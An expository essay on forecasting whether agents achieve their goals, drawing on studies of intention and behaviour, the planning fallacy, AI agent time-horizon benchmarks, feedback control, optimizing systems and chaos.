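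Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no way of assigning people could beat doing it at random. The usual way of estimating gains still gave an increase in employment of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that earlier studies had reported. This doesn't show that the real programmes had no benefit. A team from one of those earlier studies has since estimated its gains using methods that don't depend on a model's predictions.

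Bastani and colleagues show that testing a plan on data that played no part in choosing it doesn't always reveal the plan's flaws. A second model trained on separate data may be wrong in the same way as the first about choices that people rarely made in the past. When past decisions were random, researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at people who happened to receive what the plan would have given them.

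Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as noisy and combining it with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the friend knows that routes like these succeed 60% of the time on average, and that their true chances vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as his errors. He should then give equal weight to his estimate and the 60% average, which lowers an estimate of 75% to 67.5%. If he knows that the routes hardly differ, he should expect little more than 60%. Ben-Haim asks where a planner would get such figures. Someone who drives to work every day could keep records, but someone planning a first expedition to the South Pole would mostly have to guess.

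Greater ability doesn't necessarily make an agent less overconfident in the plan it chooses. More accurate estimates reduce the overconfidence, but considering more plans gives the agent more chances to choose one it has overestimated. With 100 equally good plans, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the estimation error. The agent would have to reduce its errors by nearly 40% to be no more overconfident than it was with ten plans. An observer who asks a planner how likely its chosen plan is to work should also ask how many plans it compared.

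### Choosing harder tasks

A more able agent would succeed more often at the same tasks, but it may attempt harder ones. The formula for long plans roughly shows how this affects its success rate.

Suppose an agent chooses how many steps to take on and earns £1 for each step if it completes them all, but nothing if it makes a mistake. On average it earns n × pⁿ pounds. This is highest when

n = −1 / ln(p)

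Suppose an agent completes each step of a task with independent probability p, and earns a reward proportional to the number of steps, n, only if every step succeeds. Its expected reward is proportional to npⁿ, which is highest when n = −1/ln p. At that length, its chance of success is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of p. The best length is about 100 steps for an agent with p = 0.99 and about 1,000 for one with p = 0.999. The second agent earns about ten times as much on average, but both fail on about 63% of their tasks.

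One agent might succeed at 90% of the 100-step tasks that someone else assigns it, and another at only 37%. An observer can't infer this difference from the agents' success rates on tasks they chose themselves, but those rates are what the observer needs to predict how often each agent will succeed at the next task it chooses.

The equal success rates depend on how the agents are rewarded. If failure carried a large penalty, both would choose shorter tasks and succeed more often. If no task were longer than 100 steps, the better agent would run out of harder tasks to choose and would succeed more often than the other.

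### Opponents

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their coins. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann chose heads 60% of the time, Ben could win 60% of the games by always choosing tails. To avoid giving him such an advantage, she has to choose heads and tails equally often, in a way he can't predict. The same is true for Ben.

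When both players do this, neither can improve their chances by changing strategy, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Each wins half the time. Even an observer who knows that both players want to win, reason perfectly and never put down the wrong coin still has a full bit of uncertainty about who will win, so knowing their goals doesn't help him predict the winner.

Greater intelligence doesn't help Ann while Ben chooses at random. It would help if he had a habit she could detect. If Ben chose heads 60% of the time and Ann noticed, she could win 60% of the games by choosing heads every time.

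The result can be predictable even when agents oppose each other. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will draw every game, so we can be sure that neither will win. In any two-player game without draws, the players' chances of winning add up to 100%, so training both can change who wins, but their average success rate stays at 50%.

In games of skill, an observer can often predict the result from the difference in ability. Chess organisations use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating based on past results. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score is

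E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76% of games and lose the rest, or win 52% and draw the rest. If there were no draws, an observer would need a rating gap of about 600 points to be 97% confident that the stronger player would win, which is how confident the passenger was of reaching the airport.

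The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so if both players improve by 300 points, their expected scores stay the same. It doesn't include how much either player wants to win. That seems right when both are trying, because wanting to win more than a grandmaster does will hardly help a beginner.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* applies the same mathematics to an agent attempting a task with no human opponent, as an alternative to Ord's constant failure rate. A Bradley–Terry score measures a player's strength and rises exponentially with their Elo rating. A player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength. If a task's length is treated as the opponent's strength, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time has a strength of one hour. Its chance of completing a four-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6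 gives almost the same figure, but the Bradley–Terry calculation doesn't divide the task into steps or assume that they are independent.

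## How often intended results come about

The forecast for the friend's drive used invented figures for how likely he is to keep his intention, set out and arrive in time. Psychologists have studied for about fifty years whether people do what they say they intend to. More recently, researchers have tested how long a task AI agents can complete. Neither group divides failures into exactly these three stages, but their results give some idea of what the figures should be.

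### Intending and acting

People act on their intentions about half the time, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). Much of the evidence comes from health studies in which researchers ask people whether they intend to do something and later check whether they did. Most of the mismatch comes from people who intend to act and then don't.

Exercise is the best-studied case. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants. It found that 46% of those who intended to be active failed to follow through, according to *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025). Another review put the figure at 47.6%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, *There remains a significant intention behavior gap in physical activity*.

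| | Exercised | Did not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to | 4.2% | 26.0% |

The four shares add up to 101.9%, presumably because the review averaged each one separately across studies. Rescaled to 100%, they imply that 54% of people who intended to exercise did so, compared with 14% of those who didn't intend to and 42% of everyone. Learning that someone intends to exercise should raise a forecast from 42% to 54%. If that person does exercise, the new forecast scores about 0.36 bits better than the old one. Learning that someone doesn't intend to exercise should change the forecast far more, from 42% to 14%.

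Learning whether a person intends to exercise removes, on average, only about 0.11 of the 0.98 bits of uncertainty about whether they will. The driver who reached his destination half the time was easier to predict from his goal, because when he failed, he ended up somewhere he would not have gone on purpose. People who intend to exercise and fail, by contrast, do the same as people who never meant to.

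Part of the gap between intention and behavior may come from how studies measure them. Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers often ask about a vague intention, such as exercising regularly over the next six months, and compare it with the minutes of exercise in a single week. They would rather ask people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then record who turns up.

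Other reviews measure the correlation between intentions and later behaviour instead of counting failures. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants. A correlation of 0.42 means differences in intention account for about 18% of the variation in what people do.

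An observer who already knows how someone has behaved learns less from her intention. In the 239 studies that allowed for past behaviour, Conner and Norman's average correlation fell to 0.22, which means that intention accounted for about 5% of the variation that past behaviour left unexplained. Habit may be part of the reason. Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that experience at first makes people more likely to do what they intend, because it makes their intentions steadier. With more repetition, though, the behaviour becomes automatic and depends less on intention, as with Bratman's cyclist, who rides straight home past the bookshop.

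### Experiments that change intentions

These correlations don't show whether strengthening an intention makes people more likely to act. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) tested this by combining 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a comparison group. It measured the treatments' effects by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour.

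If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in the treated group ranked above 75% of the comparison group in intention to act, but above only 64% in behaviour. Conner and Norman describe two later meta-analyses of the same kind, by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) and by McDermott and colleagues (2016), in which behaviour also changed less than intentions.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Behaviour | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
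|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The effect of intention itself is probably smaller than the last column suggests. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments whose treatments hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. A treatment can affect behaviour in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do what is asked. Still, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57 across experiments).

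The passenger can't use an effect size to estimate how likely a newly persuaded friend is to turn up, because it isn't a success rate. But it does give the passenger some reason to be cautious about how much the persuasion achieved.

### Changing one's mind and failing to act

Someone who fails to exercise may have dropped the intention, or may have kept it and not acted on it. The 46% and 47.6% figures include both cases, as do the correlations and the experiments.

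Studies that measure the same person's intention more than once give some evidence about dropped intentions. According to Conner and Norman, one study found a correlation of 0.60 between intention and behaviour among people whose intentions were stable, but only 0.27 among people whose intentions were unstable. Intentions to exercise also vary a lot over time. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the variation in these intentions came from changes within individuals over time rather than differences between people. In a study of daily intentions, the figure was 71%. If a researcher measures intentions in January and behaviour in March, many of the people who appear not to have followed through may no longer have intended to exercise by March.

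But people also fail to do things they still intend to do. Sheeran and Webb report an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after only five seconds, which left them little time to reconsider. When the experimenters divided the participants' attention, 24% forgot.

The effect of planning is further evidence that people miss actions they intend to take. In an *if-then plan*, someone decides in advance when and how to act, for example, "If I have finished breakfast, then I will take my tablet." Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who made such plans did better than people who only formed an intention (*d* = 0.65). Both groups had the intention, so much of the improvement probably came from remembering it and acting at the right moment, though making a plan could also help someone keep the intention.

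In the forecast for the friend's drive, the first two factors give him an 85.5% chance of setting out (0.90 × 0.95). This is higher than the exercise figures because people are more likely to act on an intention when the action is easy, and a single drive for someone who is relying on him is probably easier than months of regular exercise. The exercise studies show that an observer should check these two factors, but they don't give the probabilities for his drive.

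### Finishing late

An agent may also achieve its goal later than planned. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared when Canadian university students expected to finish tasks with when they did. They asked 37 students nearing the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. In two more studies, about 100 and 78 students chose tasks they meant to finish within a week or two, predicted when they would finish and later reported when they had. The average times below leave out tasks that were still unfinished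 at the last check.

| Task | Predicted time | Actual time | Finished by the predicted date | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% | Not measured |
| Coursework (second study) | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% | 74% |
| Other tasks, such as mending a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% | 70% |
| Coursework (third study) | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% | 84% |

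When students missed their predicted dates, they usually still finished the work later. By the end of the follow-up, students had finished 33 of the 37 theses, 91 of the 97 pieces of coursework in the second study and 62 of the 78 other tasks. Buehler and colleagues don't say whether students had given up on the rest or were still working on them. For the coursework in that second study, students met 81% of external deadlines but only 39% of their own predictions. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that an essay will arrive by its deadline, even when the student's own predicted date is wrong.

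The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, but fewer than half finished even by that date.

The students' confidence was a poor guide too. An observer who gave each piece of coursework in the second study a 74% chance of being on time would have had an average log loss of 1.39 bits, worse than the 1 bit from saying 50% every time. The predicted dates were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. For the theses, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. But the average overrun ranged from 18% to 84% across the four groups of tasks, so an observer can't correct such predictions by adding a fixed percentage.

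In the third study, students said their thoughts aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of these thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. In a fourth study, telling students to connect their past experience with the prediction removed the bias. In a fifth, other people predicted when the students would finish and overestimated the time. So the passenger may be too pessimistic if he judges only from how late his friend has been before.

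Later research has found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to a review in *Backward planning*. But the participants in the original studies were all students, and they reported their own completion times in every study described here except the one on theses.

An optimistic completion date may also help people finish sooner. Sheeran and Webb cite Zhang and Fishbach (2010), who found that people put more effort into optimistic goals and performed better as a result. A student who predicts she will finish on Tuesday but finishes on Friday might have taken until the following week if she had predicted Friday. Her prediction would then be partly a goal, and an observer would be wrong to treat it only as a forecast.

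### Carrying out a plan supplied by someone else

People in these studies had to keep an intention, remember it, plan the work and do it. Researchers can remove most of those stages when they test an AI system. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they were testing almost only execution.

Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers named a word. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and give the new total without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time.

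The chance that Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula for long plans, an agent with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would do about as well. Qwen3-32B's accuracy started near 100% and fell as the task went on, so an observer who measured only the first few turns and assumed independent steps would have predicted a much longer run without errors.

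The models' accuracy declined because the conversation grew longer and because their earlier errors made their later answers worse. When the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier answers with correct ones, it still did worse on turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made their answers worse.

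Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this second effect even when all their earlier answers were wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, while telling them to check their own work only partly fixed the problem.

Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. When they had to answer directly, even very large models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

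All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show what current models can do. The task is easier than driving in one respect, because numbers can be added in any order, while a driver has to complete each step before starting the next. But the scoring is strict, because it counts a task as failed after one mistake, even if the model corrects it later.

### Choosing the wrong first step

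Agents that must choose their own steps can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, questions it had to answer by following links between facts. A given link always led to the same place, and each set of facts contained a path to the answer.

The agent chose its path in one of three ways. It took whichever link looked best at each step, kept several promising paths open at once (*beam search*), or simulated where each link would lead before choosing. As questions required more steps, accuracy fell quickly with the first two methods and more slowly with simulation.

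The first step mattered most. Some links looked good at first but led away from the answer, and agents that didn't look ahead often took them and rarely recovered. When the researchers chose the first link for the agent, all three methods did equally well after a correct link and failed after a misleading one. Similarly, a driver who always takes the road that points most directly at the airport could end up on the wrong side of a river with no bridge.

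Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning step by step is not planning, and prove that an agent which always picks the best-looking next action can do arbitrarily badly. The proof is sound for such agents, but they treat step-by-step reasoning as if it always worked this way. A model that reasons at length can consider where an action leads before taking it, so the result doesn't settle how well such models plan.

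In a wider study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found planning failures in more realistic work. They collected over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a mistake didn't make a task count as longer.

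As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. In a memory failure, an agent might lose track of a condition in the original instructions. The number of steps agents could handle varied widely. An agent controlling a robot could move one block reliably but fail completely at three actions in a row, while web agents could handle tasks of that length.

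The breakdown of causes is less certain than the drop in success. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on only 40 runs. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two human annotators agreed less with each other, at 0.61. A single run could also fall into several categories, as when an agent forgets a condition and makes a bad plan as a result.

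### How success falls with task length

Counting steps makes it hard to compare a database task with a robot task. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Ord, the first version of this measurement used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. The best model at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. It reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less.

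METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, though a March correction by METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer use them to determine how long the strongest models' time horizons are.

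METR also lists ways its original tasks may differ from ordinary work. A program could score every answer, the agents never had to deal with other agents, and resource limits were loose. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do half of all jobs that take a person 16 hours.

Hamilton's curve, which replaced Ord's constant failure rate, stretched towards longer tasks as models improved, but its shape, which is set by a number *k*, hardly changed. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because it did very well at the 50% level but only moderately at 80%. A lower *k*, nearer the human value of 0.37, would have explained that difference. But Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Opus 4.5 was much like those for other models. Ord finds this puzzling and thinks noisy data may be the cause.

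### Why 99% reliability is so uncertain

A 50% chance of success is not enough for most work. To find the task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time, a forecaster has to extend a curve well beyond the part the data constrain, and different curves give very different answers. METR fits a third kind of curve, the log-logistic. Hamilton found that it fits the results slightly better than his own, but it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50%.

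| Curve | 99% horizon | Doublings needed to reach one hour at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 52 seconds | About 6 |
| Hamilton's, with *k* = 0.6 | 3 seconds | About 10 |
| METR's log-logistic | About 1 minute | About 6 |

Ord considers Hamilton's curve slightly more plausible in advance, but says the data don't show which curve is right. More data of the same kind would help only slowly. By the rule of thumb for runs without a failure, an agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row before an observer could claim that it fails at most 1% of the time. Scoring would also have to be nearly perfect, because if one good answer in a hundred were marked wrong, even a flawless agent would score only 99%.

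The human results give another reason for doubt. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that take an hour and a half. If Hamilton's curve held with *k* = 0.37, they would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. That is implausible, so a curve that fits well at middling success rates can be badly wrong near 100%.

### Comparing people and AI agents

METR's tests allow the most direct comparison, because people and AI agents attempted the same kinds of task. People's success rate fell more slowly than the agents' as tasks got longer. On Hamilton's curves, if a person and an agent both complete half of 90-minute tasks, the agent would complete 79% of 15-minute tasks and the person 70%, but the person would complete 22% of 12-hour tasks and the agent 9%. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. But Ord points out that the human results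 pool people of different ability, which could also slow the fall, as mixing two kinds of driver did.

The studies of exercise found that about half of the people who intended to exercise did so. The similarity to an AI agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon is meaningless, because METR defines the time horizon as the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The exercise and AI results also measure different parts of the forecast. Many people who failed to exercise had dropped the intention or never started. In the AI tests, the researchers assigned the task and started the agent, so the success rates mostly measure the third factor, whether an attempt succeeds once it has begun. A user who relied on an agent to start a job by itself every Friday would also need to account for the chance that it doesn't start.

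These AI results don't measure the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues compared students' predictions of when they would finish work they had chosen themselves with when they actually finished. METR's hours measure how long a person needs for the task, so an observer can't use them to work out how long the agent will take, or whether it would finish by a date it had predicted.

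## Planned actions compared with physical processes

Astronomers can reliably predict eclipses, but only about half of the people who intend to exercise do so. Astronomers measure the positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon, then apply the laws of motion. The passenger on his way to the airport instead bases his prediction on the destination. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky treats the astronomers' method as the ordinary way to predict and calls the passenger's position remarkable. Several readers disagreed, one citing a pinball machine and another a thermostat.

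### Planets and drivers

*Forward simulation* starts from the present state of a system, uses a law to work out the state a moment later, and repeats, so a model that predicts where Mars will be in ten years also gives its position next Tuesday. The model needs an accurate starting position, and any error in it carries through to the final prediction.

One commenter objects that astronomers don't calculate a planet's path step by step. According to the commenter, they fit an orbit around the Sun to their observations, adjust it for the pull of the other planets, and read off a future position directly. Some modern tables of planetary positions do come from step-by-step calculation, but the choice of method hardly matters when comparing planets with drivers. With either method, moving Mars a million kilometres today would change the forecast for ten years' time, whereas moving the friend's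 house across the city wouldn't change the passenger's forecast. The passenger's method is unusual mainly because it works from almost any starting point, and less because it skips the steps.

### The pinball objection

The commenter who raised the objection gives the example of a pinball, whose final position doesn't depend much on its starting point either. Its path off the bumpers is hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will finish in the hole at the bottom. If a ball with no goal can have a predictable end and an unpredictable path, the passenger's forecast may need no special explanation.

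Another commenter answers that an observer can predict where the ball will end up from the chances at each bounce. Take a simplified machine in which the ball falls through ten rows of pegs and is equally likely to go left or right at each row. Someone who knows only this can work out that the ball will certainly reach the bottom, and where it is likely to land, without asking where it is heading. Of the 1,024 equally likely paths, 252 (about 25%) lead to the middle slot and one leads to each end slot.

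The passenger can't do the same with his friend's turns. If he thinks that left, right and straight on are equally likely at every junction, his forecast describes Demski's random driver, who seldom reaches the airport. A passenger who knew the city and his friend very well could assign better probabilities, and his forecast would then lead to the airport. So the difference depends partly on what the observer knows. But rough probabilities are enough to predict the ball, while any good estimate of the driver's turns already has to reflect where he wants to go.

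The ball and the driver also respond differently to a change in the surroundings. If someone covers or blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, but if the council closes the road to the airport, the driver takes another route there. He will also accept a detour that first leads away from his goal, such as driving two miles south to join a motorway going north. Water, by contrast, doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later, as one commenter points out.

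Some physical processes seem to move to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one afterwards. A river blocked by a landslide fills its valley until it spills over the lowest edge. A marble on a shaken tray may hop out of a shallow dip and into a deeper one. One commenter mentions superfluids, liquids that flow without friction and can creep over the wall of a container. Another replies that even superfluids don't move to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one.

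One way to tell a planned action from a physical process is to change what lies beyond an obstacle and see whether the first step changes. A blocked river rises because water keeps flowing in, and it would rise just as far if the next valley were blocked too. A driver planning to detour south to a motorway won't do so if he hears on the radio that the motorway is closed. His first turn depends on what he expects to find later, so an observer who knows what he expects can predict that he won't turn south.

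### The thermostat

The commenter who brought up the thermostat thinks the drive is an ordinary control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. At most, they can predict that the heating will run more at night than during the day, and less during a party.

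The thermostat works by *feedback*, which means choosing each action in light of what earlier ones brought about. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room is warm enough, so the heating varies with the weather while the temperature stays steady. If the heating ran on a fixed timetable, an observer could predict exactly when it would be on, but the temperature would rise and fall with the weather. The commenter adds that an observer can recognise a control system inside a sealed box by seeing that the result stays the same while the actions change.

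This reply removes much of the mystery, since nobody thinks a thermostat is intelligent, but it doesn't show that a thermostat is as reliable as a driver. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off. If someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, the heating may run until morning without warming the room, whereas a person would close the window.

### What correction is worth

A rower is crossing a lake towards a jetty. Each stroke pushes her sideways by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Some of these errors cancel out, so if she never looks up to correct her course, her typical distance from the intended line grows with the square root of the number of strokes. After 100 strokes, the standard deviation of her sideways displacement is √100, or 10 metres.

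Now suppose that she looks before each stroke and steers to remove half of the deviation she sees. If d is her deviation and e is the new random error,

new d = ½ × d + e

Halving the deviation divides its variance by four, and the new error adds a variance of 1. The variance V settles where V = V/4 + 1, which gives V = 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres. The standard deviation gets close to this figure within three strokes and stays there however wide the lake is. After 10,000 strokes she would typically be about 1.2 metres off, compared with 100 metres if she had never looked.

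If she corrects a share c of the deviation, the standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − (1 − c)²) metres, as long as c is more than 0 and less than 2.

| Share of the deviation corrected | Standard deviation after 100 strokes |
|---|---|
| None | 10 metres |
| 10% | 2.3 metres |
| 50% | 1.2 metres |
| 100% | 1.0 metre |
| 150% | 1.2 metres |
| 200% | 10 metres |

The rower doesn't need to correct accurately. Removing a tenth of the deviation each time is far better than removing none, and overcorrecting by half works as well as undercorrecting by half. But she must steer in the right direction. If she turned the wrong way and increased each deviation by half, she would be about 3 kilometres off after 20 strokes.

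Old information also makes her less accurate. If she tries to remove the whole deviation but goes by where she was one stroke earlier, she keeps overshooting and is about 8 metres off after 100 strokes, which is almost as bad as not looking. If she removes only half the deviation, she stays within about 1.5 metres even with the same old information.

The calculation for long plans assumed that each step was either right or wrong, and that one uncorrected mistake would make the plan fail. But the rower reaches the jetty even though every stroke is slightly wrong.

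### Systems that return to course

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a much larger set of starting states (its *basin of attraction*), even when something disturbs it on the way. This covers the ball, the thermostat and the driver. The definition applies to the whole system, such as the driver, his car and the city together, and doesn't require any part of it to have a goal.

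One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. Someone can overwrite the guess with another number halfway through, and the program will still arrive at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a number they were using.

A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because if something knocks it into a new orbit, it stays there. Billiard balls rolling around a table aren't one either, because moving one of them a few inches changes where they all stop. The universe, which is drifting towards an even spread of matter and energy, doesn't really qualify either. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to that state, so the target is hardly smaller than the set of starting points. Predicting that the universe will end up there would therefore add almost nothing to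 the base rate. One of the commenters on the pinball makes essentially this point.

A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome more disturbances. Without the robot, a barrier would stop the ball, but a good enough robot would lift it over. Flint considers this a difference of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance each system can absorb and how large they can be.

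By this definition, the pinball objection is partly right. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define the concept count a system that settles into one state, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. A process doesn't have to be either for a forecaster to predict its outcome. If nobody is going to put a barrier in the valley, a forecaster can predict where the ball will end up as confidently without the robot as with it.

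A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley under gravity may be easier to predict than one that a robot carries there. The robot makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing a single bit of its memory could stop it working, and another tiny change could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. No comparably small change to a ball would send it uphill. The observer also has to consider uncertainty about the robot's goal, which doesn't arise when only gravity moves the ball.

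### When looking less often works better

Judging by the rower's figures, an agent should look as often as it can. Robots that learn by copying people have been an exception. Engineers usually let such a robot plan a short sequence of movements and carry out several of them before it looks again, because it succeeds more often that way. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

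Their explanation is that the robots remember too little. Most act on only the last one or two camera images, while the person they copy remembers much more. Suppose the person paused before picking up a table leg. A robot imitating the pause can't tell from two images how long it has already waited, so it may go on waiting. If it carries out several movements before looking again, it gets past the pause.

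In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. When it learned from people and used two images, it did best if it made six movements between looks. When it learned instead from a program whose movements depended only on what the robot could see, it did best by looking after every movement. When the program also paused and made repeated adjustments, the robot again did better by looking less often.

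Giving the robot more memory had a similar effect. With 16 or 20 images in memory, the robot that had learned from people did best when it looked again after every movement or every second one. The tests also included real robots, one of which had to tip a single pill out of a bottle.

| Images remembered | Success, looking every 2 movements | Success, looking every 8 movements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
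| 8 | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rate behind the 90% could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. But the same reversal appeared in a second task, sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Memory was not the only influence, because a simulated robot trained on just 100 demonstrations did best with four movements between looks even when it could see everything the demonstrating program used.

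The rower always knew which jetty she was heading for, but one of the simulated robots had two good ways of pushing a block into place and switched between them until its time ran out. Each correction made sense for one of the two plans. An agent that checks its surroundings often must also remember what it has decided to do, which fits Bratman's view that people benefit from not constantly reconsidering their intentions.

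### Chaos

The rower's uncorrected errors grew slowly because each stroke added a new one to the total. In a *chaotic* system, each step multiplies the existing errors. Tiny differences in the starting state then grow exponentially, even if the system follows a law with no randomness.

A simple example is to replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4 × x × (1 − x) repeatedly. Starting from 0.300, the number after eight steps is 0.448. Starting from 0.301, it is 0.719. The gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.271, roughly doubling at each step on average. After one or two more doublings it would be as large as the whole range, and a forecast based on the wrong starting number would be useless.

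If errors double at each step, a forecast lasts for

T = log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

steps. With a starting error one-thousandth of the largest acceptable error, T is about 10. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds only another 10 steps. A forecast of 100 steps would require a starting error about 10³⁰ times smaller than the acceptable one. Similarly, if errors in weather forecasts doubled every two days, extending a ten-day forecast to twenty days would require measurements 32 times as precise. The planets also move chaotically, but their errors take millions of years to grow by much, so next century's eclipses are safe.

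A chaotic process can have a predictable result even when its path is hard to predict. Bumpers magnify small differences in a pinball's direction, but the ball still ends up in the hole.

Someone who can act on a chaotic system doesn't have to predict it far ahead. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* considers a controller that keeps x near a target by making small changes to the multiplier, which was 4 in the example. If errors double at each step, the controller must gain at least one bit of information per step, which means measuring x about twice as finely as the accuracy it must maintain.

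Over 100 steps, the controller gathers at least 100 bits, which it can get from 100 ordinary measurements. To be as accurate after 100 steps, a forecaster would also need about 100 extra bits, but would have to get them all from one impossibly precise measurement at the start.

### What feedback cannot overcome

Feedback fails when an agent has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), expressed this as the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose a controller has R possible responses to D possible disturbances and, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. Then, however well the controller responds, at least D/R different results remain.

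A ferry is crossing a river to a quay. The current may carry it anywhere from 0 to 11 berths downstream of its target berth, and all twelve distances are equally likely. The helmsman has three rudder settings, which bring the ferry back upstream by 0, 4 or 8 berths. Even if he knows exactly how strong the current is, he can only make sure of landing at the target or one of the three berths just downstream of it, a range of 12/3 = 4 berths. With twelve settings, one for each distance, he could reach the target every time.

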